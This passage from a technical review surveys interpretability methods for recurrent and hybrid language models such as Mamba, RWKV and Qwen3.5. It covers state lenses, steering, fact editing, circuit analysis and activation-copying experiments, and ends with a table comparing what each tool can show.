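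Large edits to the state can nevertheless change what the model generates. Young picked target tokens that the model had ranked between 100th and 1,000th. He then wrote the matching direction into the state at three consecutive positions, at three times the size of a normal write. The target appeared in all 300 continuations of 20 tokens, up from a third. Across 1,200 trials with four kinds of target, the rate was 25%, so the edit must have failed for the other three kinds.

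In another edit, Young amplified the atoms in Qwen3.5-4B that were most active at sentence boundaries, and the number of newlines per 400 tokens fell from 16.8 to 11.2. Amplifying random atoms raised it to 19.0, although that edit was twice as strong. This suggests that the state carries information about boundaries that affects layout, but it doesn't show whether the gates respond to the same information.

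### A lens for the recurrent state

An SAE needs a new dictionary for every head. A lens translates internal vectors directly into the model's vocabulary. The simplest version, the logit lens, applies the model's output layer to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, which assumes that vectors there have the same format as those at the final layer. The more recent Jacobian lens corrects for differences in format. For each layer, researchers compute the derivative of the final residual vectors with respect to the vector at that layer, then average it over many prompts to get a matrix J. For a new vector h from that layer, J·h estimates what h contributes to the final vectors, and the output layer converts this estimate into a ranked list of words.

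Wang and Reid (2026) extended this method to Mamba in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*. They flattened each layer's state into a list of numbers s, computed J, the average derivative of the final residual vectors with respect to s over 1,000 Wikipedia passages, and applied the output layer to J·s. The model stays frozen and no decoder learns to recognise particular concepts, so this method involves less guesswork than the auto-encoder study.

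The gates affect J because their retention factors shrink a change in the state before it reaches later tokens. But J is an average over many passages, so it can't show what a particular reset did.

Wang and Reid tested the lens on prompts that require an intermediate concept the model isn't asked to name. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the concept ranks higher on the lens's list in its best layer. For a joint readout, they scaled the translated residual vector and the translated state to the same length and added them. As a control, they shuffled the state's coordinates before translating it. The table gives the scores for Mamba-2 with 2.7 billion parameters.

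| Task | Residual stream | State | Joint | Joint with shuffled state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with several steps | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Multilingual mapping | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Order of operations | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Poetry | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Association | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Typo correction | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.35 |

The concept can be read more reliably from the state than from the residual stream in all six tasks, and the joint readout is best in five. In Mamba-1 and two versions of Mamba-3, a plain sum of the two readouts beats the residual stream in at least five tasks. Reading only the residual stream of a Mamba model therefore misses some of the information the model has computed.

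The last column calls for some caution because, in four of the six tasks, even the shuffled state raised the score above that of the residual stream alone. Part of the joint readout's gain therefore doesn't come from the state's content. This may be because the score counts the best of 63 layers, so any variation between layers adds chances of a hit. For poetry, the real state adds almost nothing beyond the shuffled one.

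The lens can also track a concept across tokens. Wang and Reid gave Mamba-2 an unfinished sentence to be completed with what lies north of the US state that has the Space Needle. At the end of "Needle", both lenses detect "Seattle", which is not in the prompt. "Seattle" stays at rank one in the layer 28 state until the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, it drops out of the top 100 in every layer during "its northern border", then returns to rank one in a later layer at the last token. The state seems to hold the city while the residual stream represents other things.

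However, the question depends on the state of Washington, not on Seattle, so the city may be a lingering association rather than a step towards the answer. Not every concept follows this course, either. The model correctly answered 5 when asked for the number of the month whose birthstone is the emerald, but "May" never reached the state lens's top 100.

In a test that left less room for choosing examples, Wang and Reid fed the models lists of 80 words and counted how many earlier words were among the lens's top five in any layer. Towards the end of the list, the count averaged 7.5 words for Mamba-1's state and 6.7 for Mamba-2's, compared with 2.1 for the residual stream of Pythia, a Transformer of similar size. With only some of Mamba-1's layers, the count was 0.3. The models may also remember words that the lens does not find.

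One could combine these traces with gate values. If the lens detects a word in a head's state up to a full stop but not after it, and the gate drops there, the two together are much stronger evidence of a reset than the gate drop alone. Wang and Reid don't report gate values.

They tested whether the models use what the lens reads, by editing the states and residual vectors along the lens's directions. The results depended on the task. With their best method, Mamba-2 put the new concept among its top five next tokens in 333 of 335 trials. When the question required a further step, such as giving Newton's first name after an edit from Einstein to Newton, the models often just named the new concept. On these questions, editing only the state of Mamba-3 produced the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials, and editing the state and the residual stream together produced it in none. The lens therefore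 finds directions that can make a model say a word, but this does not show that the model uses them to reason about the concept.

### Borrowing tools from Transformers

Much of this work adapts older methods. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025), in *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, tested several of them on Mamba and RWKV, including the tuned lens, which learns a separate translation from each layer's format into the final layer's. As in Transformers, its predictions were better than the logit lens's at every layer and improved steadily with depth.

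Paulo and colleagues also tested steering. They averaged the residual vectors over prompts that showed some behaviour and over prompts that showed its opposite, then added the difference between the averages to the residual stream during generation. In a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba, this changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with 0.2 in a Transformer of similar size. Steering the recurrent state in the same way also worked, but steering both together had less effect than the sum of the two separate effects. They suggest that changing the residual stream already changes the state, which would explain the smaller combined effect.

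State steering requires only one intervention. Paulo and colleagues added a vector for "use French" to the state of RWKV-5 just before its reply, and the model wrote a whole story in French. The decay rates in RWKV-5 are constants, so the added vector fades at a fixed rate in each channel. The story may have stayed in French because the model could read its own first French words, not because the vector lasted. Steering shows that a direction in the state can affect the output, but not what the model normally stores there.

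Facts learned in training are stored in the weights, not in the recurrent state. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, applied ROME, an editing method for Transformers, to several of Mamba's linear layers. ROME treats such a layer as a table that maps keys to values and changes one entry, for example to turn a fact about France into a fact about England. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the best place to edit a fact isn't always where activation patching locates it, so even a successful edit doesn't prove that the model normally stores the fact in the edited layer.

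### How recurrent models look things up

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, studied a task already analysed in Transformers. The model has to complete a sentence like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To see what a layer stored, they compared what each token added to the state with the states at later tokens. In layer 39, the lasting contributions came from the token right after each name.

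Either an earlier layer had already moved the names, or layer 39 moved them itself with its short convolution. To find out which, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso replaced the convolution's four inputs one at a time with values from other texts. Only the input from the previous token mattered, so layer 39 itself moves the names. To see how strongly this layer stores "Mary", a researcher should therefore look at the gate one token later.

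Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, found a similar shift under more controlled conditions. They trained small models to read pairs such as "A 2 C 3 F 9" and then give the value for a given key, such as "3" for "C". To trace the information, they replaced the relevant key with a wrong one, then restored the original internal values at one position at a time, just before the second layer.

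In a Transformer, restoring the value's position brought back the right answer. The first layer had attached the key to its value, and the second layer could then look up that value, a two-step method known as induction. In the largest Mamba, the wrong key reduced the probability of the right answer from 90.3% to 4.9%. Restoring the value's position had almost no effect, but restoring the final query brought the probability back to 90.3%, so the first layer had carried out both steps.

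Arora and colleagues then intervened inside that layer. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task, the convolution carried information about a key to the start of the next pair. In "A 2 C 3", for example, the layer joins "A" and "2" when it reads "C". The recurrent state only has to store the result and retrieve it later. A convolution spanning two tokens was enough, but Mamba failed to learn the task with a span of one.

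The gate at "C" controls the storage of the pair before it, and a component without a forget gate forms that pair. But when keys and values were no longer adjacent, Mamba could learn the task without a convolution, and it then used two layers, like a Transformer. The same architecture can therefore store the same kind of information in different places, depending on the task and the available components.

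Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, looked at large pretrained models instead. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test in which the model has to give the letter of the right option out of four. They found the same two steps in Transformer and Mamba models. First, a Gather Head collects the content of each option at the option's last token, usually a newline. Then, at the end of the prompt, an Aggregate Head in a later layer reads these summaries and picks out the right option.

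To show that few heads suffice, Bick and colleagues removed the upper layers and then almost all heads in the last two remaining layers. In the Transformer Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 66% with one Gather Head and one Aggregate Head, and fell to about 25%, the level of guessing, without either of them. Falcon-Mamba-7B needed four channels to reach 52%. They also restricted the remaining heads so that a Gather Head could combine only tokens within one option and an Aggregate Head could read only the last token of each option. They report that accuracy stayed the same, which is good evidence that these steps are enough for the task. Other heads might also be able to do it. In a Mamba-2 model, accuracy fell gradually as they removed more heads, which suggests that the heads have overlapping roles.

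Bick and colleagues' account offers another reading of gates that respond to newlines. In an Aggregate Head, the newline carries the summary that the head needs, so a large Δ there would store that summary. The accompanying drop in retention could look like the head discarding earlier input. A Gather Head should clear its state when a new option begins, and an Aggregate Head's state should change little between newlines. They didn't check the gates for these patterns, but anyone with the models could.

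They disagree with Arora and colleagues about whether Transformers and Mamba retrieve information in fundamentally different ways. They attribute the disagreement to differences between the models studied, since small networks trained on artificial pairs may not develop the same mechanisms as large ones trained on text. That seems likely, and it limits how far the finding of off-by-one storage in the small models applies to the large ones.

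### A warning from a shell game

In hybrid models, the recurrent state may not contain the relevant information. Bick and colleagues prevented nine attention heads in the hybrid Zamba2-7B from aggregating and left its Mamba-2 layers unchanged. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while scores on tests of general knowledge stayed at about 70%. The aggregation needed for MMLU evidently happens in the attention layers rather than the Mamba-2 layers.

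*Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (Dingqiang Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can locate a ball in a video after it is hidden under one of three identical cups and the cups are repeatedly swapped. (Dingqiang Ye did not work on *LongMamba*.) The paper starts from Qwen3.5-4B, which has 24 Gated DeltaNet layers and eight attention layers, and makes the attention layers recurrent too. After each group of video frames, each attention layer computes the keys and values it stores for that group from its own output instead of its input. After fine-tuning on games with at most 30 swaps, the model was right in 99% of games with 50 swaps.

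To find out where the model keeps the ball's position, Ye and colleagues ran two games, A and B. Midway through game A, they copied in part of the model's memory from game B and counted how many of the later answers switched to those from game B.

| What they copied from game B | Answers that switched |
|---|---|
| Stored keys and values of the attention layers | 98% |
| The same, but only for the latest group of frames | 83% |
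| States of all 24 Gated DeltaNet layers | none |

Three quarters of the layers in this model have forget gates. The copied states show that the answers don't depend on any ball position those layers hold, at least while the attention layers hold their own. Even so, the gates might well dip at every swap, and a reader of the plot might conclude that those layers update the ball's position.

Copying only the recurrent states leaves game A's position in the attention layers. If both kinds of layer held the position and the model relied more on attention, the result would be the same. The model is also unusual, because Ye and colleagues built it so that attention could do the tracking. Grazzi and colleagues' theorem about negative factors implies that ordinary Gated DeltaNet layers are poorly suited to tracking an arbitrary number of swaps. Mazaheri found that a recurrent layer in the unmodified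 Qwen3.6-27B did contribute to tracking objects that change places. The shell game therefore doesn't show that recurrent layers in hybrids are idle. Still, copying the states from another input is a quick check, and it should come before any detailed interpretation of the gates.

### Matching tools to questions

Most of these tools don't change the gates. To find out whether a gate causes the model to keep or lose something, researchers have to change the gate's values while leaving the rest of the layer in place, as Yarden and colleagues did with Δ in the phonebook task. They still need another tool to find out what the state held.

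| Tool | What is stored? | Where? | For how long? | Does the model use it? | Is the gate the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate plots and cumulative retention | no | no | an upper limit for one layer | no | no |
| Auto-encoder on the state | yes, apart from the decoder's guesses | only with a decoder for each layer | yes, by varying the passage length | no | no |
| WriteSAE | candidates only | one head at a time | only through the formula | partly, by erasing or adding atoms | no |
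| State lens | yes, for single words | yes, by layer | yes, token by token | no, unless edits change the answer | no |
| Steering | no | roughly | no | shows only that a direction can have an effect | no |
| Restoring or copying internal values | yes, if the two texts differ in one respect | yes | yes, if repeated at several distances | yes | no |
| Removing heads | no | yes | no | yes, if a specific ability fails | no |
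| Changing only the gate values | no | yes, by layer and token | yes, if recall is tested at several distances | yes | yes, with controls |
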